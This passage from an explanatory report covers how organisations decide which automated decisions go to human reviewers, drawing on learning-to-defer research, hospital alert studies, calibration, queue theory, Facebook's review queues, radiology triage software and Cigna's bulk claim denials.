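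Mozannar and Sontag also argued that the classifier should specialise in the cases it will keep, so their training method does not penalise it for mistakes on cases that go to a person. Alves and colleagues object that this makes the system fragile when staff are away, because the classifier must then decide cases it was not trained to get right. The objection is especially strong for an organisation whose queue regularly overflows. Training the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards avoids this problem. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that it also lets engineers use standard models and algorithms for the classifier.

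Raghu and colleagues (2019) treated deferral as a question of triage and human effort. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) point out that some of these methods are difficult to use in practice because they need several people's judgments on each case. Many others need a human judgment on every case in the training data. A bank normally pays one analyst to look at an alert, so it has one judgment for each alert that reached a person and none for the rest.

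Most of these methods also place no limit on anyone's workload. If one reviewer is better than the model and all the other reviewers on every case, the best rule sends that reviewer everything.

### Fraud analysts with limited time

Alves and several colleagues at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, designed DeCCaF to deal with both problems. A classifier estimates the probability that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent. A second model, trained on past cases that each had only one analyst's judgment, estimates the probability that a particular analyst would judge a particular application correctly. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. Because some errors cost more than others, the designers give costly cases more weight when they train the two models.

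Assigning a batch of cases together can produce better results than assigning them one at a time. Suppose two analysts can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about case X and a 90% chance for case Y, while Ben has a 90% chance for X and 60% for Y. If the system assigns X first and gives it to Ana, Ben gets Y, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving X to Ben and Y to Ana raises it to 1.8.

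Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. The applications were artificial but modelled on real ones. A separate model raised alerts, and the system divided them between the classifier and nine simulated analysts. The researchers simulated each analyst's decisions by reversing some of the correct answers, with a probability that depended on the details of the application. They ran 25 variations of each of six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three ratios between the cost of rejecting an honest applicant and the cost of accepting a fraudster.

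In the scenario with fewer alerts and the middle cost ratio, a missed fraud cost 1 and a wrongful rejection cost 0.057. Letting the classifier decide every alert cost 4.58 per 100 alerts. Random assignment reduced this to 4.0, an earlier learning-to-defer method adapted to respect the limits reduced it to 3.63, and DeCCaF reduced it to 3.4. About half of DeCCaF's reduction came from involving people, and the other half came from choosing who got which case.

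Across the six scenarios, the researchers report an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of errors. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of them. In the sixth, where wrongful rejections cost least and there were fewer alerts, it did no better than random assignment. In that scenario, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right worse than random guessing would have.

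The experiment is better evidence about who should review a case than about how many cases to defer. To measure how well the system matched cases to analysts, the researchers gave roughly a tenth of the alerts to the classifier and a tenth to each analyst, so people always decided about nine tenths. A real bank with too few reviewers would have the classifier decide a far larger share.

The team's earlier work on FiFAR, a dataset with 50 simulated analysts, gives reason for caution about these methods. Some analysts relied heavily on the model's score, some considered only a few features of an application, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older customers. The researchers limited how many cases each analyst could review in each batch. They created 300 test scenarios by varying the batch size, the share of cases that people could review and the number of absent analysts.

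The simplest method declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With all four types of analyst in the team, it beat both methods that tried to predict each analyst's errors. The total cost of errors was 918 for the model alone, between 746 and 768 for the simple method, and between 765 and 790 for the other two. Alves and colleagues suggest that the data had too few fraud cases to estimate the analysts' errors well. The more elaborate optimiser did best when every analyst in the team had the same dominant habit, such as following the model's score, probably because their errors were easier to predict.

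Extra capacity also barely helped the simple method. When all the analysts were present and had equal limits, raising the share of cases they could review from 20% to 50% changed the cost from 755 to 759 in small batches and from 752 to 750 in large ones. The additional reviews did about as much harm as they prevented, so another minute of review was worth almost nothing, and a bank in that position would gain nothing by hiring more analysts of the same quality.

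The simple method did worse on fairness. With small batches, full attendance and equal limits of 50%, it wrongly rejected one age group at about 3.4 times the rate of the other, compared with 2.8 times under the optimiser. A bank might accept a slightly higher total cost to reduce that gap.

Matching cases to people can also be unfair to staff. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They propose occasionally giving every analyst random cases, which makes comparisons fair and provides data for retraining.

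### Learning about reviewers as they work

DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst, and its results worsened with less data. A newly hired reviewer has no such record, and an experienced one may improve or tire. Several 2026 works try to relax the assumptions that reviewers have long records and stable abilities. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that research on deferral with workload limits is still largely offline, meaning its methods learn from a fixed set of past decisions. The paper's method learns what each person or model is good at as cases arrive, and keeps each one's workload within a long-run limit.

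*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the pool of reviewers to change and their reliability to drift. Its method uses feedback only on whether the chosen decision-maker was right, which is closer to what an organisation would find out. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as depending on how much work they have already done, and sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for people.

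*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which a language model answers some cases and defers others to experts. The penalty for deferring a case depends on how busy the experts are, and their feedback arrives late and only on the cases they receive. If the system wrongly estimates that experts don't help with a certain kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and gets no evidence that would correct the mistake. It therefore has to defer a few cases where experts seem unlikely to help in order to keep learning.

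### Alerts in hospitals

Medical researchers often evaluate a model that selects patients for treatment by its net benefit. This is the share of patients whom it correctly selects, minus the share whom it selects unnecessarily multiplied by an exchange rate, w:

net benefit = true positives / n − w × false positives / n

Here n is the number of patients, and w is the harm of one unnecessary intervention relative to the benefit of a necessary one. Doctors usually derive w from the lowest risk at which they would act. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk but no lower accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each useful one, so w is 1/9.

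The formula assumes that somebody can act on every selection. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines realized net benefit as the part of the net benefit that a hospital can obtain with its resources. In one of its examples, an intensive care unit has three free beds, and a model selects ten patients, six of whom need intensive care. The ordinary formula counts the benefit of treating all six, although at most three can have a bed.

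Singh and colleagues also consider surgical beds that the hospital can convert for patients at very high risk. Conversion recovers some of the lost benefit but makes each unnecessary admission more costly. Like the price of review, this higher cost means the extra capacity is worth using only for the most valuable cases.

In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) simulated alerts in a hospital network with about 700 beds in Sherbrooke, Quebec. Each alert would prompt a doctor to discuss goals of care with a patient at high risk of dying within a year, and to record the patient's wishes about resuscitation. The researchers trained four models on earlier admissions and tested them on 22,034 hospital stays in 2017 and 2018.

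Because doctors' time was the main constraint, they first chose an alert rate of 10%, or about 6 alerts a day (2,204 over the year), and derived the threshold from it. For the best model, the threshold was a 48% predicted risk of death. Yet among patients whose wishes were on record, most of those with a predicted risk above 10% to 15% preferred not to be resuscitated, so many patients below 48% might also have benefited from the conversation. A threshold of 10% to 15% would have triggered alerts for more than half of all stays, so much of the gap between 15% and 48% reflects the shortage of doctors' time.

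Doctors were already recording these wishes in 69% of stays by patients who died within a year. If every alert led to a discussion, the best model would raise that figure by 10.7 percentage points, and one more patient would benefit for every 5.4 alerts. The weakest would raise it by 5.4 points and take 10.9 alerts to benefit each additional patient. Doctors would ignore some alerts in practice, so these estimates are optimistic.

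To calculate net benefit, Taseen and Ethier inferred the exchange rate, w, from what doctors had done. The doctors had recorded wishes in 2,599 stays by patients who died within the year and in 5,049 stays by patients who survived it, which gives a w of about 0.51. At that rate, only two of the four models had a higher net benefit than usual care.

The weakest model had the same C-statistic, 0.77, in both of the network's hospitals, meaning that 77% of the time it would give a patient who died a higher score than one who survived. But it took 8.8 alerts to help one more patient in one hospital and 114 in the other. Alerts added little in the second hospital because doctors there already held most of these discussions without them. Only 4 of the 456 alerts there would have identified a dying patient whose wishes nobody had recorded.

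The value of a better model also depends on how scarce the reviewers are. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, used 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital to simulate a clinician who could see 8 patients a day and tried to identify those likely to return as emergencies. If the clinician worked only on Mondays, a model that used laboratory results found three times as many of these patients as a standard score called HOSPITAL (258 against 86). If the clinician worked every weekday, the model found only 54% more than HOSPITAL (672 against 437).

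Additional visits were also less likely to find patients who would later return. With the laboratory model, a clinician working only on Mondays saw 866 patients, about 30% of whom later returned. Working all week added 3,333 patients, of whom only about 12% returned. Additional reviewer time therefore becomes less valuable as capacity grows.

A score also has to be available while the reviewer can still use it. A model without laboratory results was about as accurate as LACE, another standard score, but the Monday clinician found 155 returning patients using the model and only 91 using LACE. LACE is available only on the day a patient leaves, so the clinician using it could choose only among patients leaving that Monday. The model's score was available from the end of surgery.

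### Calibration

All these calculations multiply a probability by a harm, so the probability has to be about right. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual error rate, so about 30% of the decisions given a 30% chance of error should turn out to be wrong. A model can rank cases correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it always reports half the true probability.

Some calibration errors don't change which cases go to a person. If all mistakes are equally harmful and all cases take equally long to review, a model that halves every probability still ranks the cases correctly, so reviewers with a fixed amount of time open the same ones. Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities either, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. With a rejection cost of 0.2, it accepts a positive prediction whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96,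 because both are above the threshold of 0.8.

When harms differ, the size of the error probability affects the ranking. Suppose the model is overconfident about the large transfers of type B and puts their chance of error at 0.5% instead of the true 2%. Their apparent value then falls from 1 to 0.25 per minute, below type D. Reviewers spend the whole day on types C and A, and avoid about 9,000 units of harm instead of 11,000. They open none of the 200 large transfers, which contain four errors on average, each causing 1,000 units of harm.

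This kind of overconfidence is also hard to detect. In 200 transfers, an error rate of 2% produces about four errors and a rate of 0.5% produces about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A common measure of calibration groups cases with similar scores, compares the predicted and actual frequencies in each group, and averages the gaps. For DeCCaF's classifier, the average gap was between 1.1 and 4.8 percentage points. That may be good enough for choosing among fraud alerts, where the probabilities are fairly high, but an error of 4.8 points is more than twice the size of a true risk of 2%.

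*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. As a partial remedy, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A platform whose model is overconfident in one language could similarly defer more cases in that language without changing the threshold for other languages. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learning risk scores in cardiac surgery, warns that poor calibration reduces net benefit even when a model ranks patients well.

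Poor calibration for one group can also perpetuate itself. Suppose the system is wrong in 20% of its decisions about speakers of a minority language but estimates the risk of error at 1%. If an error does 20 units of harm and a review takes 6 minutes, reviewing one of these cases avoids about 0.67 units of harm per minute on average, which is above the cutoff of 0.5. But the system calculates 0.03 and defers none of these cases, so engineers get no labels to correct the estimate.

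An organisation can break this cycle by reviewing some cases from every group at random, whatever their scores, and adjusting the scores to match the error rates it finds. Reserving 5% of the reviewers' day, or 720 minutes, would allow 120 six-minute checks. If each of those minutes would otherwise avoid 0.5 units of harm, the organisation would give up at most 360 units of avoided harm a day, and less if the random checks also find errors.

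## The review queue: order, waiting time and congestion

People can wait hours for a review even when an organisation defers no more cases than its reviewers can handle on average. Queues form because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. How long a case waits depends on how busy the reviewers are and the order in which they take cases.

### Why a nearly full queue is slow

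The simplest model has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can complete an average of μ an hour, with review times that also vary at random. If λ is below μ, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can complete 10 cases an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number of cases waiting or under review | Average time to a decision |
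|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

Raising arrivals from 9.5 to 9.9 an hour adds only one case every two and a half hours, but it makes the average case take five times as long.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) derives waiting times for hospital scans from this model. Let ρ be λ / μ, the share of time the reviewer is busy. The probability that exactly n cases are in the system is ρⁿ × (1 − ρ), so the average number is ρ / (1 − ρ). By Little's law, a general result about queues, this average equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the average time each case spends in the system. Dividing the average number by λ gives the formula for that time, 1 / (μ − λ).

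The delay comes from a lack of spare capacity. Suppose a reviewer can check 10 cases an hour, and 10 extra cases arrive at once. If 8 cases normally arrive each hour, the reviewer has room for 2 more and clears the extra cases in about 5 hours. If 9.9 arrive, the reviewer has room for only 0.1 more, and clearing them takes about 100 hours. Quiet periods don't make up for this, because a reviewer with an empty queue can't start on cases that haven't arrived yet.

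If λ equals or exceeds μ, the average never settles and the queue keeps growing. This happens to the organisation with 40 reviewers when it defers 10,000 cases a day and can review 2,400. Cutting deferrals to exactly 2,400 wouldn't be enough, because it would leave no slack.

Cases wait much less when reviewers share one queue. If 40 reviewers can each complete 10 cases an hour, 380 cases arrive every hour, and each reviewer has a separate queue, the average case takes 2 hours. If the reviewers share a single queue, a case waits only when all 40 are busy, and the average wait before review falls to about 2 minutes. Even a shared queue slows down near its limit, and at 399 arrivals an hour the average wait is nearly an hour. Sharing also requires reviewers who can handle any case. If only two reviewers speak Somali, the queue for Somali posts behaves much more like the single-reviewer model,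 however many other reviewers the platform has.

### Moving one queue at Facebook

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to predict how changes would affect its review queues. The simulator replays past cases one by one, using their arrival times, review times and views, along with the reviewers' schedules and skills. Facebook wanted a simulator for two reasons. Hiring and retraining are hard to reverse, and live experiments give misleading results when the same reviewers work on several queues, because a change to one queue affects the others.

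In one example, reviewers in Texas handled queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handled queues B and C. Facebook considered moving queue B to Texas, where the team had 1,660 reviewer hours available. The move would have increased the team's work by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation, the share of available time that reviewers spend on cases, would have risen from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a case entering the queue to the final decision would have risen from 189 seconds to 1,343, or from about 3 minutes to 22.

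The spare time fell about eightfold, from 59 hours to 7, and turnaround rose sevenfold. This is close to the change expected from the formula, although Facebook's system is far more complicated. The hours come from historical records, but the turnaround times are the simulator's predictions. Makhijani and colleagues also caution that the paper's plots use simulated data and disguised scales, and show only the direction of an effect.

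In this example, utilisation was 96.4%, and the remaining 3.6% of reviewers' time kept turnaround at 3 minutes. A manager might see that spare time as waste and try to fill it. Utilisation is difficult to measure because reviewers are inactive for parts of their shifts. Facebook estimated these periods partly from gaps in mouse and keyboard activity. If it overestimated productive time by 3%, a team that appeared to have this much spare time would have almost none.

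### Which case to review next

Taking cases in order of arrival is simple, but it makes a threat of violence wait behind a hundred mild insults. The c-mu rule ranks waiting cases by

c × μ

where c is the harm from each further hour of waiting and μ is the number of such cases a reviewer can complete in an hour. It resembles the earlier ranking by harm avoided per minute of review, except that it counts the harm that builds up during the wait.

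Suppose a text post does 3 units of harm an hour and takes 3 minutes to review, while a video does 10 units an hour and takes 15 minutes. The text has an index of 3 × 20 = 60 and the video 10 × 4 = 40, so the text goes first. Together, the two posts then do 3.15 units of harm before their reviews end, compared with 3.4 if the reviewer starts with the video. Although the video does more harm per hour, making it wait 3 minutes adds less harm than making the text wait 15.

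Mathematicians have proved that versions of this rule are close to the best possible under certain conditions, but Makhijani and colleagues explain why those conditions fail in content moderation. The theory assumes that arrival and review rates stay constant and that there are enough reviewers for the work, and neither was true at Facebook. It also assumes that the harm from waiting is known when a case arrives and that each further hour does at least as much harm as the last. But the harm from a post depends on its severity, which nobody knows until a reviewer looks at it, and on its views, which may surge and then fade.

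The last problem is the practical one of measuring how fast harm is growing. A general version of the rule uses the current rate, as if harm grew smoothly, but views arrive one at a time. The platform has to count them over some interval, and the theory doesn't specify how long it should be. If a post had 10,000 views in its first hour and will have 100 in its second, a ranking based on the past hour would put it near the top after most of the harm was done. Predicted views would be a better guide, and Facebook's system used such predictions.

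Meta, Facebook's parent company, listed three main factors in its ranking in November 2024:

- severity, or how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline;
- virality, or how quickly people are sharing it;
- the likelihood that it violates the rules.

Together, these factors roughly estimate c, the expected harm from leaving a post up for another hour. They don't include review time. Makhijani and colleagues describe a measure that does, review value, which compares the bad experiences a review prevents with the effort it takes. The factors also cover only the harm from content that stays up. A harmless post that the system has hidden by mistake would score low on likelihood of violation, yet its owner loses something with every hour of waiting.

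Meta adopted this approach because its reviewers had spent most of their time on posts that users reported, many of them harmless or trivial. The new ranking directs reviewers towards more serious content, but a severe post that the software rates as mild will wait behind less serious ones.

Giving some topics more weight in a ranking can also reduce coverage of widely seen posts overall. Facebook simulated a formula that multiplied a post's predicted views by an extra weight if the post was likely to be about civic matters, health or COVID. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible increase in reviews of widely seen posts on these topics, with only a modest fall in overall coverage. Raising the weight further produced smaller additional gains on these topics and larger losses overall.

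### Cases at the back of the queue

If all reviews take equally long on average, moving some cases forward delays others by the same total amount, because priority rules don't add reviewer time. For the reviewer who completes 10 cases an hour and receives 9.5, cases take an average of 2 hours without priorities. If half the cases are urgent and the reviewer drops other work whenever one arrives, urgent cases take an average of 11 minutes and the rest take 3.8 hours.

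If arrivals rise to 9.9 an hour and half are still urgent, the average time for urgent cases rises by about half a minute, while the average for the others goes from 3.8 hours to almost 20. A manager who tracks only urgent cases would hardly notice that the queue was close to failing. Waiting times for the lowest priority give a much earlier warning.

Low-priority cases can also starve, meaning that reviewers hardly ever reach them. Makhijani and colleagues note that this easily happens to a whole queue if its reviewers can also work on a more important one. An ageing rule prevents this by raising a case's priority as it waits. Facebook simulated the formula

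priority = p + α × commit(t)

where p is the estimated probability that the case will need escalation, and commit(t) grows with the time t that it has spent in the queue. The weight α determines how much waiting counts. Suppose α × commit(t) adds 0.1 for each hour. A case with a p of 0.1 that has waited 10 hours has a priority of 1.1 and goes ahead of a new case with a p of 0.9. If waiting adds only 0.05 an hour, the older case has a priority of 0.6 and the new one goes first.

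In the simulations, a larger α meant that fewer cases missed the promised maximum turnaround, but the cases most in need of escalation took longer. Ageing spreads delay more evenly, but it can't keep every case within the promised maximum if the queue is overloaded, because eventually all the waiting cases are old.

Ageing suits some decision classes better than others. The harm from a refused loan or a frozen account usually grows as the person waits. A post may do most of its harm on its first day, so moving it forward in the queue on the third day uses a review that could have prevented more harm elsewhere. But if the post is hidden and its owner is waiting to have it restored, there is still a good reason to review it.

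An organisation can also reserve a share of reviews for each group of queues. Facebook simulated 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable cases in A and C. One method, strict ranking, always took cases from A first, then B, then C. The other reserved 40% of assignments for B and 60% for A and C together, with A ahead of C. Strict ranking produced more total review value when reviewers were scarce, because they worked almost entirely on A. With more reviewers, reserving shares produced more, probably because strict ranking put all of B ahead of the more valuable cases in C.

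### BACID: admitting cases according to congestion

Ordering the queue well doesn't help much if too many cases enter it. BACID, an algorithm by Lykouris and Weng, sets the cutoff for review based on the length of the queue, so nobody has to forecast the day's arrivals.

When a post arrives, the system immediately keeps or removes it, whichever has the lower expected loss. BACID then compares the loss from leaving that decision alone with the congestion from adding another post to the queue. Let r be the expected loss in each period if the decision stands, and ℓ the post's lifetime, the number of periods for which people will view it. Without a review, the expected loss is r × ℓ. Let Q be the number of posts of the same type already waiting. BACID admits the post for review if

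β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The constant β converts losses into queue lengths. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types multiplied by the longest lifetime.

Suppose there are two types of post, videos and texts, and both have a lifetime of 500 periods, so β is about 0.032. An unreviewed video has an expected loss of 0.4 per period, or 200 in total. Multiplying 200 by β gives about 6.3, so BACID admits a new video if six or fewer videos are waiting. A text has an expected loss of 0.1 per period, or 50 in total, so BACID admits it only if at most one text is waiting. The longer the queue, the larger the expected loss a post needs to be admitted. This lets less important posts in when the queue is short, so reviewers still have work.

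BACID multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the rate at which reviewers can complete that type, then sends reviewers the oldest post of the type with the largest result. Suppose reviewers can complete 0.2 videos or 0.5 texts per period. With seven videos and two texts waiting, the results are 1.4 for videos and 1.0 for texts, so a video goes first. When only four videos remain and two texts are still waiting, the result for videos falls to 0.8 and a text goes next. If reviewers neglect a type, its queue grows until BACID selects it.

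Lykouris and Weng measure performance by average regret, the extra loss per period compared with an ideal plan. That plan is made with advance knowledge of arrival rates and staffing, and its chosen posts are reviewed without delay. BACID's regret grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post attracts viewers, so if that time becomes 100 times as long, the upper limit on regret rises about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no rule in a broad class can improve on square-root growth in every setting.

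With a fixed threshold, regret can grow in proportion to the lifetime, so a lifetime a hundred times longer may raise regret a hundredfold. Suppose one post arrives every minute and reviewers can complete one every two minutes. If the threshold admits no posts, the reviewers sit idle. If it admits them all, the queue grows by one post every two minutes until posts wait longer than their lifetimes, and reviewers spend all day on posts that nobody views any more. A threshold that admits only some types avoids both outcomes on an average day, but reviewers may still sit idle when most arrivals are of a type it excludes, and the queue may still grow too long when most are of a type it admits.

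Lykouris and Weng tested BACID in a simulation of 500,000 periods in which staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five rules that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted its admissions to the expected arrivals and staffing, but not to the number of posts waiting. It probably failed because it admitted as many posts as reviewers could handle on average, which left none of the slack that the waiting-time formula shows is needed.

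These results come from a simplified model. BACID takes as input how long each type of post will attract viewers, and it assumes that views stay constant over that time, which is far from true of a viral post. Counting only posts of the same type also works badly when there are thousands of types, because each type's queue is short even when the total queue is very long. Lykouris and Weng therefore group types that take about equally long to review and count all the posts in a group. An organisation could adopt the central idea without the exact formula by raising its deferral threshold when the queue lengthens and lowering it when the queue shortens. Cases below the threshold keep their automatic decisions, so this is only safe for classes in which it is acceptable to leave those decisions unreviewed.

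### Reviews that teach the system

The basic version of BACID takes as given how harmful each type of post tends to be. If the system still has to learn this from reviewers' labels, the order of the queue can prevent it from doing so.

Lykouris and Weng give an example with texts and videos. Half of the texts are harmful, so the automatic decision about a text is often wrong, and texts stay in circulation much longer than videos. About the videos, the system has no data yet, but 95% of them are harmful. A common learning method assumes the greatest plausible benefit from reviewing each type, which normally leads a system to try unfamiliar options. It fails here because the texts still build up a longer queue and go first every time, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without labels, the system keeps every video, although removing them all would be right 95% of the time.

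Reviewing one video has little value by itself, since the automatic decision about it would usually be right if the system had learned the type. But the label from that review would correct the decisions about all later videos. The extended algorithm, OLBACID, therefore has a separate queue for labels. If the system can't yet determine whether keeping or removing a type is better on average, a post of that type may enter this queue, and reviewers take it before anything else. The label queue holds only one post at a time, so it can't crowd out other work. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, OLBACID soon learned that the videos were harmful, while the other approach never sent one to reviewers.

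Lykouris and Weng prefer this to setting aside a fixed part of the team for labelling, which can't adapt to fluctuating arrivals and may waste reviewer time. OLBACID needs fewer labels as it learns. But it assumes that the harmfulness of each type never changes, so it stops requesting labels to learn from once it is confident. If users then start posting harmless videos of a new kind, the system might keep removing them all, so an organisation still needs some random checks.

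### Urgent scans in radiology

Hospitals use software that checks scans for one urgent condition, such as a blocked artery in the brain, and moves scans that may show it to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so the software affects only how long each patient waits. Thompson and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculated this effect.

In their main example, one radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes to read a scan and is busy 80% of the time. One patient in ten has the disease. The software flags 95% of the patients who have it and, by mistake, 11% of those who don't. The radiologist interrupts other work to read a flagged scan. Their model gives these average waits, not counting the reading itself:

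| Patients | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Not flagged | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| All patients with the disease | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| All patients without it | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |

The average patient with the disease waits 36 minutes less. Thompson and colleagues also give the saving as about an hour, but that is impossible because the original wait was only 40 minutes. They cite stroke research in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes that treatment came sooner. If the whole saving led to earlier treatment and the benefit grew in proportion, about 9% of patients would have less disability.

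The software misses 5% of patients with the disease. They are as ill as the others but wait 49 minutes instead of 40, because the radiologist reads flagged scans first, and about half of those are false alarms. A busier department increases both the time saved for flagged patients and the delay for missed ones. If the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, flagged patients still wait only about 2 minutes, while missed patients wait 3.9 hours instead of 3.2. In a quiet department the software saves only a few minutes, because there is hardly any queue.

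Setting the software to flag more scans means it misses fewer sick patients, but it also puts more healthy people at the front of the queue. If it flagged every scan, the order would be the same as without it. The best setting therefore depends on how busy the department is as well as on how accurate the software is.

Patients with a different urgent condition are worse off, because the software isn't designed to detect it. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the model to departments that use several tools at once. They found that tools for some brain conditions can substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent ones. In the example above, if several tools together flagged 40% of scans, unflagged patients would wait about 64 minutes. This would usually include a patient with a brain haemorrhage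 that none of the tools detects.

A department with several tools that flag scans can read all flagged scans in order of arrival or rank them by the urgency of the suspected condition. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking generally saves more time for patients with the most urgent condition but causes longer delays for those with other time-sensitive conditions. They checked their formulas against simulations but not against records from departments using several tools. An earlier study had validated the single-tool version on clinical data. A hospital considering another tool can enter its caseload and reading times into their software to estimate how much longer patients with conditions that no tool covers would wait.

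## When a human review counts as a review

Queue models count a case as finished once a reviewer records a verdict. A reviewer can do that without opening the file, so a short queue doesn't prove that anyone is catching errors. If the organisation's 40 reviewers spend 86 seconds on each of the day's 10,000 deferred cases, it will record 10,000 completed reviews and an empty queue. But if a proper review takes 6 minutes, its effective review capacity is still 2,400 cases a day.

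### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna checks some bills through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on the bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, who can sign a denial, so on paper the process automates only approvals.

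In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed and more than 12,000 hours at 6 minutes a claim. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

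Cigna replied that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It added that patients have already had the treatment by the time a claim is denied, and that their physicians can resubmit a bill with a corrected diagnosis code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before they approve a denial.

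The 94% describes the claims that software pays, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors check the others. Cigna's better defence is that the question is simple. If its policy covers a vitamin D test for about 200 diagnoses and the bill lists none of them, a doctor can confirm the mismatch very quickly. But the software has already found the mismatch, so the doctor's confirmation adds almost nothing. A doctor could add something by asking whether this patient needed the test, which requires the patient's records.

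Nick van Terheyden, a physician with a Cigna plan, had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna eventually paid. One reversal can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's reply gives an error rate.

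Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let these claims proceed because Cigna's own requirements call for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The court may therefore have to decide whether a quick signature meets that requirement. In August 2026 the two sides were still taking evidence, and their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a trial date of 30 November 2027.

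### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, the relevant evidence, the skill to interpret it, the authority to overturn the system's decision, and freedom from any penalty for doing so. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, a specialist with an hour for each case can't judge whether a patient needed a test if the file contains only two codes.

According to ProPublica, the doctors reviewing PxDx claims lacked time and evidence. They had medical training and the authority to approve a claim, but it is less clear whether they could do so without a penalty. Cigna says the doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but ProPublica reports that each one received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which would have made a doctor who opened every file look slow.

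Penalties for overriding the system are often indirect. Suppose a reviewer has a target of 60 cases a day, and approving the system's decision takes 6 minutes while overturning it takes 20, because an override needs a written explanation. Each override then takes an extra 14 minutes, enough time to approve two more cases. Reviewers can learn to agree with the system without anyone threatening them. A reviewer without real authority may serve mainly to take the blame, and Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term for this position, "moral crumple zone".

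The best evidence on how review time affects decisions comes from patent examiners, who grant more patents, and weaker ones, after promotions that cut the time they get for each application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, compared the decisions of individual American examiners before and after a series of these promotions, so the result doesn't merely reflect differences between strict and lenient examiners. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which might explain some of the extra grants, but experience alone would not be expected to produce weaker patents.

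American patent examiners have about 19 hours for an average application, so these effects appeared even with more time per case than most content moderators or fraud analysts will ever have. Extra time probably makes a difference however long the review already is. Time pressure also seems to push people towards the outcome that takes the least work. Hurried patent examiners tend to grant applications because they have to justify a rejection, while hurried doctors using PxDx would be expected to deny claims because a denial took only a click.

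### Legal tests of human involvement

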